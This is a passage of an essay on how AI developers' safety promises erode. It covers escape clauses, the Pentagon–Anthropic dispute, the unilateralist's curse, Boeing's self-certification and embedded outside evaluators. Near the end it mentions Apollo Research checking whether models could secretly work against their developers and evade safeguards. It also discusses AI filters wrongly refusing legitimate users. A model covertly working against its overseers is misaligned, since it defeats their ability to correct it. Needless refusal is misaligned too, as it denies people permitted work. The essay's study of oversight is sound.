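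Neither of the first two commitments in Appendix A obviously applied, because Google and OpenAI were close behind and nobody had shown that all the leading developers had contained the risk. When Anthropic delayed its next model at the end of the month, Amodei called the decision proactive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The delay, which came nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause, was voluntary, so the company can end it whenever it chooses.

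### OpenAI's clause and Google's weapons pledge

OpenAI added its own escape clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. It said it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

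OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than the one in Anthropic's second version because it depends on a public release rather than a forecast that a rival is "on track." OpenAI must also announce the change, which makes it harder to loosen its requirements quietly. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and it has an incentive to judge its own as better.

Clauses of this kind also become less reliable as the number of rivals grows. If a company's promise holds only while all five of its rivals behave, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of behaving, the chance that the promise holds is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If several companies have such clauses, the first careless release can free all of them from their promises, and each company's retreat can give the next a further reason to follow.

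Google's pledge not to pursue AI for weapons had no escape clause, and the company later ended the pledge by deleting it. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against Google's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over much of the Maven work, so Google's withdrawal mainly changed which company did it.

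Google's pledge lasted more than six years, partly because its wording left room for much military business. It ruled out technology whose principal purpose was to injure people, but Google still won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to 9 billion dollars in 2022. On 4 February 2025 the company dropped the pledge. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, justified the change in a blog post, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Google still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

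Competition was not new, since Google had known in 2018 that other companies would sell to the Pentagon. The original pledge had cost it one modest contract and calmed a revolt among engineers it badly wanted to keep. By 2025 military work was worth much more and employees had less power to object, so Google had more reason to break the pledge.

### A customer that refused the limits

People can dispute the tests and forecasts behind a pause, but a company either allows a particular use of its product or forbids it. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to 200 million dollars, and Claude became the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful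 use".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a risk to the military supply chain or compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to national security. He refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for the Pentagon to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The government had previously reserved such measures for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

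In the same week, Anthropic dropped one promise and kept another under heavy pressure. In terms of the payoff example, a pause would have stopped the company's main work until its safeguards were ready, while refusing two uses put only part of its revenue at risk, though that part turned out to be large. Giving in on those uses would also have hurt the company, because everyone would have known the same day and its employees cared intensely about the two limits. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the limits, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. By contrast, few customers would have noticed whether a threshold for automated research had been crossed.

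Other companies quickly took the work. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose on classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the designation. Altman said it included the same prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, though OpenAI had accepted the "lawful" standard that Anthropic rejected. He later conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit language on surveillance.

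Other suppliers replaced Anthropic almost completely, though military users needed months to change systems. Whether Anthropic's refusal reduced the danger therefore depends on the terms its replacements accepted. If OpenAI's limits hold, the public argument over the refusal may have helped to spread them. If the only effective limit is that uses be lawful, the refusal changed only the supplier, and the government can loosen that limit by changing its own rules.

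Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had issued its designations under two different laws. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked one designation in March, and in August the court found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Because the rulings concern separate legal powers, both can stand, and Anthropic remained shut out despite winning in California. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling against it still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

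The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer needs that ability to enforce any limit on how customers use its products. If the ruling stands, a supplier that wants to sell to the American military has a reason to give up that ability before anyone asks it to break a promise.

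## How a single decision-maker misjudges risk

A company can keep all its promises and still misjudge the danger. Its tests may miss a serious fault, or it may hold back something harmless. How often it makes such mistakes depends partly on its evidence and incentives, and how much a mistake matters depends partly on who else can decide.

### One judge, five judges and any one of five

Suppose a new technology should be withheld, and anyone who examines it has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving it. If one company decides for everybody, the chance of a mistaken release is 10 percent.

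Suppose instead that five companies examine the technology independently, that each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving it, and that nobody releases it unless at least three approve. There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, so the chance that exactly three approve is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.0081. The chance that exactly four approve is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.00045, and the chance that all five do is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. These add up to 0.00856, so the majority wrongly approves the technology about 0.9 percent of the time.

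Now suppose that any of the five companies may release the technology without the others' agreement. It stays off the market only if all five judge correctly, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The chance that at least one company releases it is therefore about 41 percent. The companies are as competent as before, but a mistaken release is nearly fifty times as likely as under majority rule.

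The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the advantage of majorities in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes his theorem for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that all voters are equally competent, that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the chance approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time in a group of three, 68 percent in a group of five, and about 98 percent in a group of 101. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

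### The unilateralist's curse

Nobody can make rival states or companies abide by a vote, so many dangerous technologies resemble the case in which any one of five may go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the result the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each of N agents wants to take a certain action only if it would benefit everyone. None of them knows the action's true value, so each makes an estimate with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the action is in fact harmful, and each agent has a chance p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that somebody takes it is

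1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, p, the chance that a given agent acts, is about 16 percent. The chance that at least one agent acts is then about 50 percent with four agents and 58 percent with five. No agent in the model is selfish or biased towards acting, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the true value, while its highest estimate tends to rise further above it. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 1.16 standard deviations with five agents and 1.54 with ten.

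The formula also gives how much one actor's restraint reduces the risk. If one of the five companies in the earlier example never releases the technology, the other four still can, and the chance of a mistaken release falls only from 41 to 34 percent. With two companies, the same restraint would lower it from 19 to 10 percent. Restraint by one actor therefore achieves less as more actors become able to release the technology.

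Secrets are particularly fragile because one disclosure is enough to end them. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, but after war broke out he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project.

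Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge those two decisions. They are more confident that Thomas Austin was wrong to import a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for sport in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not. The rabbits' descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

Having more actors can also improve the odds of finding a solution. If five states each have a 10 percent chance of finding a way to keep advanced AI under control, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one succeeds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that other states will adopt such a method if the state that finds it shares it. That seems likely if the method has few drawbacks, but one that makes AI much less useful could meet the same resistance as a pause.

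### Allowing for the curse

An agent that knows about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model, an agent deciding alone should act when its estimate of the action's value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 for each agent if two can act, and to 1 if four can.

Other actors' restraint is also evidence that a technology is dangerous. Suppose that a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that five companies each judge it correctly 90 percent of the time. One company finds it safe, then learns that the other four have independently found it dangerous. Its own finding multiplies the odds of safety by 9, and each of the others divides them by 9, so the odds are now 1 to 729. The company should hold back, even though its own finding favored safety. For this reason, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*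 argues against treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw of agents in general.

A company rarely knows why its rivals have held back from a technology. They may not have examined it or may be unable to build it, in which case their inaction is little evidence of danger. Similarly, if a rival releases nearly everything it builds, its latest release is almost no evidence of safety.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents who can act alone should do so less often, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They could hold a vote, or imagine one and follow its likely result. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would help because it reduces five chances of a mistaken release to one. In the example with five companies, the risk would fall from 41 to 10 percent. A dominant actor whose decision settles the matter for everyone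 has the same effect, so one decision-maker can be much safer than five who act freely, although a majority vote would be safer still.

One objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt whether the principle would have improved history. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that the curse may have offset too much obedience in more deferential times. The objection is weaker for technologies that could cause a catastrophe, because a single bad release could outweigh the benefits of many good ones.

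### Judges who share the same mistakes

A majority of five judges is much better than one judge only if the five make their mistakes independently. Judges often make the same mistakes even when they never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that judges who rely on the same evidence, methods or concepts tend to be right or wrong together. Five AI companies that run similar tests and hire from one another are likely to miss some of the same dangers.

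Suppose that in half of all cases the five judges rely so heavily on the same evidence that they reach the same verdict, and in the other half they judge independently. The majority's error rate is 0.5 × 10 percent + 0.5 × 0.86 percent, or about 5.4 percent. If one judge's error is enough to cause a wrong decision, the same calculation gives about 25 percent.

| How often all five reach the same verdict from shared evidence | One judge errs | Majority of five errs | At least one of five errs |
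|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 0.9% | 41% |
| Half the time | 10% | 5.4% | 25% |
| Always | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared evidence makes the majority less reliable, but it also weakens the curse because the most optimistic judge is less likely to be an outlier. In the middle row, even a thousand judges would not bring the majority's error below 5 percent, because in half of the cases where one judge would make a mistake, all of them would make the same one. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem that allows for common causes such as shared evidence, and concluded that large groups are fallible but do better than small ones.

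Shared incentives do more damage because they can make every company's judgment worse. Suppose five companies judge a dangerous technology independently, and commercial pressure raises each one's chance of approving it from 10 to 30 percent. The chance that a majority approves it rises from 0.9 to 16 percent, and the chance that at least one company goes ahead rises from 41 to 83 percent. If the pressure pushed each company's chance of error above 50 percent, a majority would be wrong more often than a single company.

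### How Boeing helped to certify its own aircraft

Aircraft certification provides unusually detailed evidence of what happens when a company judges the safety of its own product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, lets some Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, check on its behalf that designs meet its requirements. They know the aircraft well, but they are checking their own employer's designs.

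Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor's reading, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the expense of training pilots in simulators. CBS News reports that this training could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its Southwest Airlines contract alone. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its harshest judgements may be partisan, but it draws on company emails and an estimated 600,000 pages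 of records.

Boeing could influence how closely the FAA examined the MCAS software by how it described it. It presented MCAS as part of an existing function and did not classify it as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. An authorised representative agreed to this description in 2013. Anthropic had similar freedom when it both defined and interpreted its threshold for automated AI research. An actor with that freedom may sincerely believe that a borderline case falls on the side that suits it.

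Boeing also had a test result that it did not share with the FAA, and no rule required it to. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to recognise and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, a delay that Boeing's own analysis rated as potentially catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) found in a 2021 audit that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA relied on Boeing for much of its evidence, so its review was not a fully independent check on Boeing's judgment.

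Once a company has chosen a design and promised it to customers, it has a reason to doubt bad news about it. In 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA raised concerns within the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the 737 MAX crashes. Colleagues dismissed some of the concerns and did not investigate others thoroughly, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA.

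In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, warned that exhausted workers were skipping procedures and asked Boeing to halt production temporarily. By his account, he said that the military would stop in such conditions, and the head of the 737 programme replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing was then increasing production from 47 to 52 aircraft a month. The committee did not establish that factory errors caused the crashes, so Pierson's account is better evidence of how Boeing weighed a pause than of why the planes crashed.

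A company can reach the answer it wants without hiding or inventing evidence if it repeats a test until the product passes. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous product 10 percent of the time. An engineer who believes the product is safe may look for a flaw in each test it fails, fix the test and try again. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five tests clears the product is 41 percent, the same as if five companies each tested it once and any one of them could release it. A single decision-maker can thus recreate the unilateralist's curse by repeatedly reconsidering refusals but never approvals.

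### What the surveys and audits measured

In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 percent of the authorised representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to The New Daily (2020). A later draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, which the House Transportation Committee reproduces, found that 43 percent thought the agency delegated too much certification to industry, and 49 percent thought it would not address safety concerns. Neither survey measured how often employees approved something unsafe.

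The inspector general's 2021 audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for the MAX, but that the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases that alleged undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff or interference with their work.

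Boeing kept pressuring the FAA despite worldwide scrutiny after the MAX crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the plane's recertification, Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, which the company had misjudged before the crashes. DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the agency's oversight of 737 and 787 production was still not effective.

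The evidence shows that a company's interests can affect which facts reach a regulator, even when qualified employees have noticed the danger. It does not prove that delegation usually makes aircraft less safe, because the FAA had an excellent safety record before the MAX and investigators chose the case because it had gone badly wrong. No study here compares similar aircraft with and without delegated certification.

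### The cost of too much caution

A decision-maker can also refuse something that would have done more good than harm. Let p be the chance that a technology is dangerous, B the benefit of releasing it if it is safe, and H the harm if it is not. Release is worthwhile when (1 − p)B is greater than pH, which means that p must be below

B / (B + H).

Suppose a technology would bring society 10 units of benefit if it is safe and 90 units of harm if it is dangerous. Releasing it is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is below 10 percent. A company that would receive 5 units of the benefit and bear 3 units of the harm would release it at any risk below 62.5 percent. An official who would get 1 unit of credit for a success and 60 units of blame for a disaster would refuse it at any risk above 1.6 percent. Both may estimate the risk correctly and still make the wrong choice for society.

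An official who wrongly blocks a safe product makes a mistake that is harder to notice than approving a dangerous one, because people hurt by a product can complain or sue, while people who would have benefited from one may never hear of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes the consequences of deciding wrongly either way on a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. A country that wrongly halts could lose economic, scientific and medical benefits and fall behind countries that carry on, while wrongly continuing could mean human extinction. When the possible harm is that large, caution is justified even at a low probability, but somebody still has to estimate the probability.

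When many actors are free to act, others usually correct one actor's excessive caution. If five companies can each release a beneficial technology, and each independently wrongly rejects it 10 percent of the time, the world loses it only if all five are wrong. The chance of that is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If Anthropic's filters block a legitimate biologist, she can try another company.

A gatekeeper's excessive caution is much harder to correct. If all five companies must approve the technology, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is 41 percent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Their example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. A gatekeeper inclined to refuse alone should therefore ask why the others would approve, just as a developer inclined to go ahead alone should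 ask why the others have refused.

### When the best-informed actor should decide

People who favor letting one dominant actor decide reply that it usually knows more than anyone else and can decide faster. Its engineers built the system, and it may have data that an outside panel would need months to understand.

A large enough advantage in knowledge justifies ignoring a vote. *Range of Asymptotic Behaviour of the Optimality Probability* (Berend and Sapir, 2006) gives the rule for combining independent judges of known accuracy, which is to weight each vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge is right. Suppose an expert is right 95 percent of the time and four other people are each right 65 percent of the time. The expert's weight is 2.94 and the others' weights add up to 2.48, so the group should follow the expert even if all four disagree. The expert alone errs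 5 percent of the time, while a simple majority of the five errs about 14 percent of the time. But if the others were each right 70 percent of the time, their weights would add up to 3.39, and the group should overrule the expert if all four disagreed with the expert.

Berend and Sapir cite simulations of five-person committees whose members' accuracy varied at random between 50 and 100 percent. Following the best member alone was the ideal rule in about 20 percent of committees, and an equal vote was ideal in only about 2 percent. In the rest, the ideal rule gave better members more weight without ignoring everyone else. A rule counts as ideal here only if it is best for every possible split of opinion, including rare ones such as the best member against everyone else, so these figures don't measure how often each rule gives the right answer.

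The calculation assumes that the expert has no stake in the decision, but a developer usually does. Suppose a company approves 98 percent of its safe products but also 30 percent of its dangerous ones, because stopping is expensive. If a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before the company decides, one that it approves has a 77 percent chance of being safe, while one that it rejects has a 97 percent chance of being dangerous. Outsiders should therefore take such a company's warnings much more seriously than its reassurances.

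Knowledge inside a company may also fail to reach its decision-makers. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing had not listened to engineers with relevant expertise when it certified the 737 MAX and the 787. In such cases, deferring to the company means deferring to managers who may know less than their staff.

The dominant actor's judgement should outweigh a panel's when the actor is far more accurate than the panel's members, has little to gain from either answer, and would lose valuable time by consulting them. But the best-informed party is not always the quickest to act in an emergency. According to Good Morning America, an FAA analysis after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash estimated that there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, stayed as it was. The FAA let the plane keep flying and grounded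 it only on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

A group can use different rules for stopping an activity and for restarting it. Suppose five independent judges each misjudge an activity's safety 10 percent of the time, and any one of them can halt it. A dangerous activity then continues only if all five wrongly approve it, a chance of one in 100,000. A safe activity has a 41 percent chance of being halted needlessly, but a majority can then lift the halt, so the loss is the delay.

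## Who the restrained actor answers to

A company or state that holds back alone has nobody to correct it, whereas five judges who share the power to halt and restart an activity can correct one another. Even if the company or state judged every risk perfectly, the people its decisions affect would have had no say in them. Philosophers disagree about whether this lack of a say is wrong in itself or only dangerous.

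### The kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never beats him or gives him unwelcome orders. The slave does as he likes only while the master allows it, and the master could sell him tomorrow, or die and leave him to a crueller heir. Pettit therefore rejects the common view that a person is free as long as nobody interferes with him.

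Pettit concludes that freedom means non-domination, or not living at the mercy of another's unchecked will, even a kind one. One person dominates another by having the power to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not he uses it. Interference that the affected person controls is not domination. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit describes a drinker who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard, with instructions to return it only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over tonight, he is not dominating the drinker, because the drinker set the terms and can end them. For the same reason, Pettit thinks laws can restrict people without dominating them if the people have an equal share of control over those laws.

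If an AI company withholds a dangerous model, people outside the company are safer, but only because its managers chose caution. The managers could reverse that decision next month, and outsiders could neither stop them nor vote them out. Pettit's argument is therefore less an objection to the restraint than to the company's unchecked power to end it.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that the loss of freedom depends on how likely the interference is, so if there is only one chance in a thousand that the master will interfere, the slave loses very little freedom. Pettit replies that the chance may be so low only because the slave flatters his master, and that someone who must keep another person in a good mood is not free. This reply works well for people who live under one roof, but it is less convincing for a company and the millions of strangers who never meet it and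 are exposed to whatever it decides.

### When a refusal is power over others

Some people reply that a private party does not rule anyone by declining to act. A baker who closes his shop takes nothing that belonged to his customers, and a developer that delays a model takes nothing that people had a right to. If disappointing people were enough to dominate them, turning down a job would count as dominating the employer.

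That is a good defence of the baker, but Pettit counts some refusals as interference, such as a pharmacist refusing, without good reason, to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs. The baker's customers can go to another shop. If a service is worth 100 to a customer and the next-best supplier's is worth 95, she loses 5 when refused and won't put up with much to avoid it. If the next-best is worth only 20, she loses 80, and the supplier can make heavy demands on her.

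When other suppliers can easily replace what an actor withholds, its restraint achieves little and gives it little power over customers. A gatekeeper's restraint can achieve a great deal because customers have no other supplier, which also gives the gatekeeper power over them.

Dependence alone is not domination. The political theorist Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), calls power arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules known to everyone concerned constrain it. Households depend completely on their electricity company, but the company has little arbitrary power over them if it may disconnect only those who don't pay, after a warning and with a right of appeal. Restraint therefore gives an actor arbitrary power over others when they depend on what it withholds and it can refuse them at will. Cutting off an existing customer can easily meet this test.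 Delaying a model that nobody uses yet does not, although restarting the work exposes people to a risk they never accepted.

### Cloudflare and the neo-Nazi site

Cloudflare, an American company, protects websites against attackers who flood them with fake traffic to force them offline. In 2017 about a tenth of all internet requests passed through its network. Its customers included the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had long refused to drop lawful customers for their opinions.

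On 12 August 2017 a white supremacist drove a car into a crowd of counter-protesters in Charlottesville, Virginia, killing Heather Heyer. The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, mocked her. GoDaddy and Google stopped registering the site's web address, and on 16 August Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, ended his company's protection of it. He said the last straw was the site's claim that Cloudflare secretly shared its ideology. In an email to his staff he called the decision arbitrary, said he had woken up in a bad mood, and wrote that no one should have that power.

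Prince's account fits Lovett's definition closely, since he followed no rule and the site could not appeal. The site depended on Cloudflare less than it first seemed, because a small competitor, BitMitigate, soon offered to protect it, though the site struggled for months to keep a web address. Prince worried more that only a few companies could protect a controversial site from a serious attack, so their managers could in effect decide what stayed online. He argued that courts and legislators, not companies, had the legitimacy to make such decisions.

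In August 2019, two years after dropping the neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, dropped the forum 8chan, which he called lawless by design. A gunman had posted a manifesto there before killing 23 people in El Paso, Texas. The forum returned under a new name in November.

Cloudflare published a fuller policy on 31 August 2022. Prince and Alissa Starzak, who ran its public policy, distinguished hosting a site's content from protecting a site against attack. The company would be more selective about what it hosted, but it would not withdraw protection over offensive views, just as a telephone company would not cut off a customer for bigoted speech. An actor that uses an unchecked power, even for a good purpose, shows others that it has that power. Prince and Starzak wrote that after the first two cases, authoritarian governments had increasingly asked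 Cloudflare to drop human rights groups, often quoting the company's own reasons.

Cloudflare made its first exception to the policy after three days, when it blocked Kiwi Farms on 3 September. Users of the forum hunted down and harassed people, many of them transgender. Prince said there was an immediate threat to human life and that the danger was growing faster than the police could respond. He called blocking the site a dangerous decision for a company like his to make. The policy still had some value, because he now had to justify an exception to a published standard. But nobody outside the company could have made him follow it, and neither the forum nor its victims had anywhere to appeal.

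### Starlink and the attack near Crimea

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. That September, Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones communicated through Starlink and lost their connection before they arrived.

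The political scientist Ian Bremmer reported in October 2022 that Musk had refused to provide Starlink in Crimea, and The New York Times reported in July 2023 that he had turned down a request to support a sea-drone attack there. In his biography *Elon Musk*, published that September, Walter Isaacson wrote instead that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it to Sevastopol because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected himself. He had thought that Musk made the policy that night, but Musk now told him that he had only reaffirmed an existing policy, which the Ukrainians had not known about. The Washington Post corrected the extract it had printed.

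The correction matters because switching off a service during an attack withdraws something an army relies on, whereas declining to extend it looks more like the baker's refusal. But Ukraine had no comparable network to turn to, so Musk's answer decided whether the attack could go ahead. Isaacson reports that the Russian ambassador had warned Musk that an attack on Crimea could bring a nuclear response. Musk's fear may have been reasonable, but he had to weigh it without a government's intelligence, and he did not answer to the people who would suffer if he overestimated or underestimated the risk. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said the surviving ships went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities.

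Musk later gave a different reason, that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without government approval. He also said he would have obeyed an order from the president. If so, the American government could have overruled him, though Ukraine could not. Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea drones on 29 October 2022, so his refusal delayed such an attack by about six weeks at most.

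In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious episode. Three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, Musk told an engineer to cut coverage in areas that included parts of the Kherson region. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Soldiers lost contact with one another, surveillance drones disconnected, and a Ukrainian official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters was right, Musk cut off a service that troops were using in battle, as Isaacson had wrongly said he did off Crimea.

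The Pentagon began buying Starlink service for Ukraine under contract in 2023, which gave SpaceX a government customer to answer to. But in March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's whole front line would collapse if he turned the system off, and promised never to do so. Like Pettit's slave, the Ukrainian army had to hope he would not change his mind. The same control can also help Ukraine, as in February 2026, when SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry blocked terminals that Russian forces were using without permission by admitting only those on an approved list.

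### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Cloudflare and SpaceX had no outsider with inside access who could report on their decisions. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier AI developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for its rivals.

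Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and one source said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

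Anthropic announced its terms a week later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six people from METR received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment.

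METR's embedded team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company withholds the architecture because METR may also work with other developers, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

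Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories agreed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified without revealing what was cut. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Evaluators in a middle tier can publish without approval but receive less information than METR. METR is the only organisation in the top tier, and Anthropic decides who joins it.

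METR had already shown that it would contradict the company when it concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, according to an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News. METR did that work under looser terms, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The narrower categories should give readers more to judge by, but the first reports from the embedded team will show whether they do.

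No law obliges Anthropic to keep the evaluators. The writer SE Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke at will any authority METR has over it. In Pettit's terms, Anthropic remains the master, because it invited the inspection and can end it. Dismissing METR would embarrass Anthropic publicly, which gives METR some protection.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI on the same day as Amodei. On 16 November the company named four assessors, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and gave each a separate task:

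| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | A team of six for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower survey than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
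| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

In many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It also chooses which employees the assessor Apollo may interview, and can withhold information on grounds of security risk, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. If an employee OpenAI did not choose approaches Apollo, Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, a restriction that Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale criticises in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

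OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, but the logs don't show it and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its findings, but it cannot report the outage.

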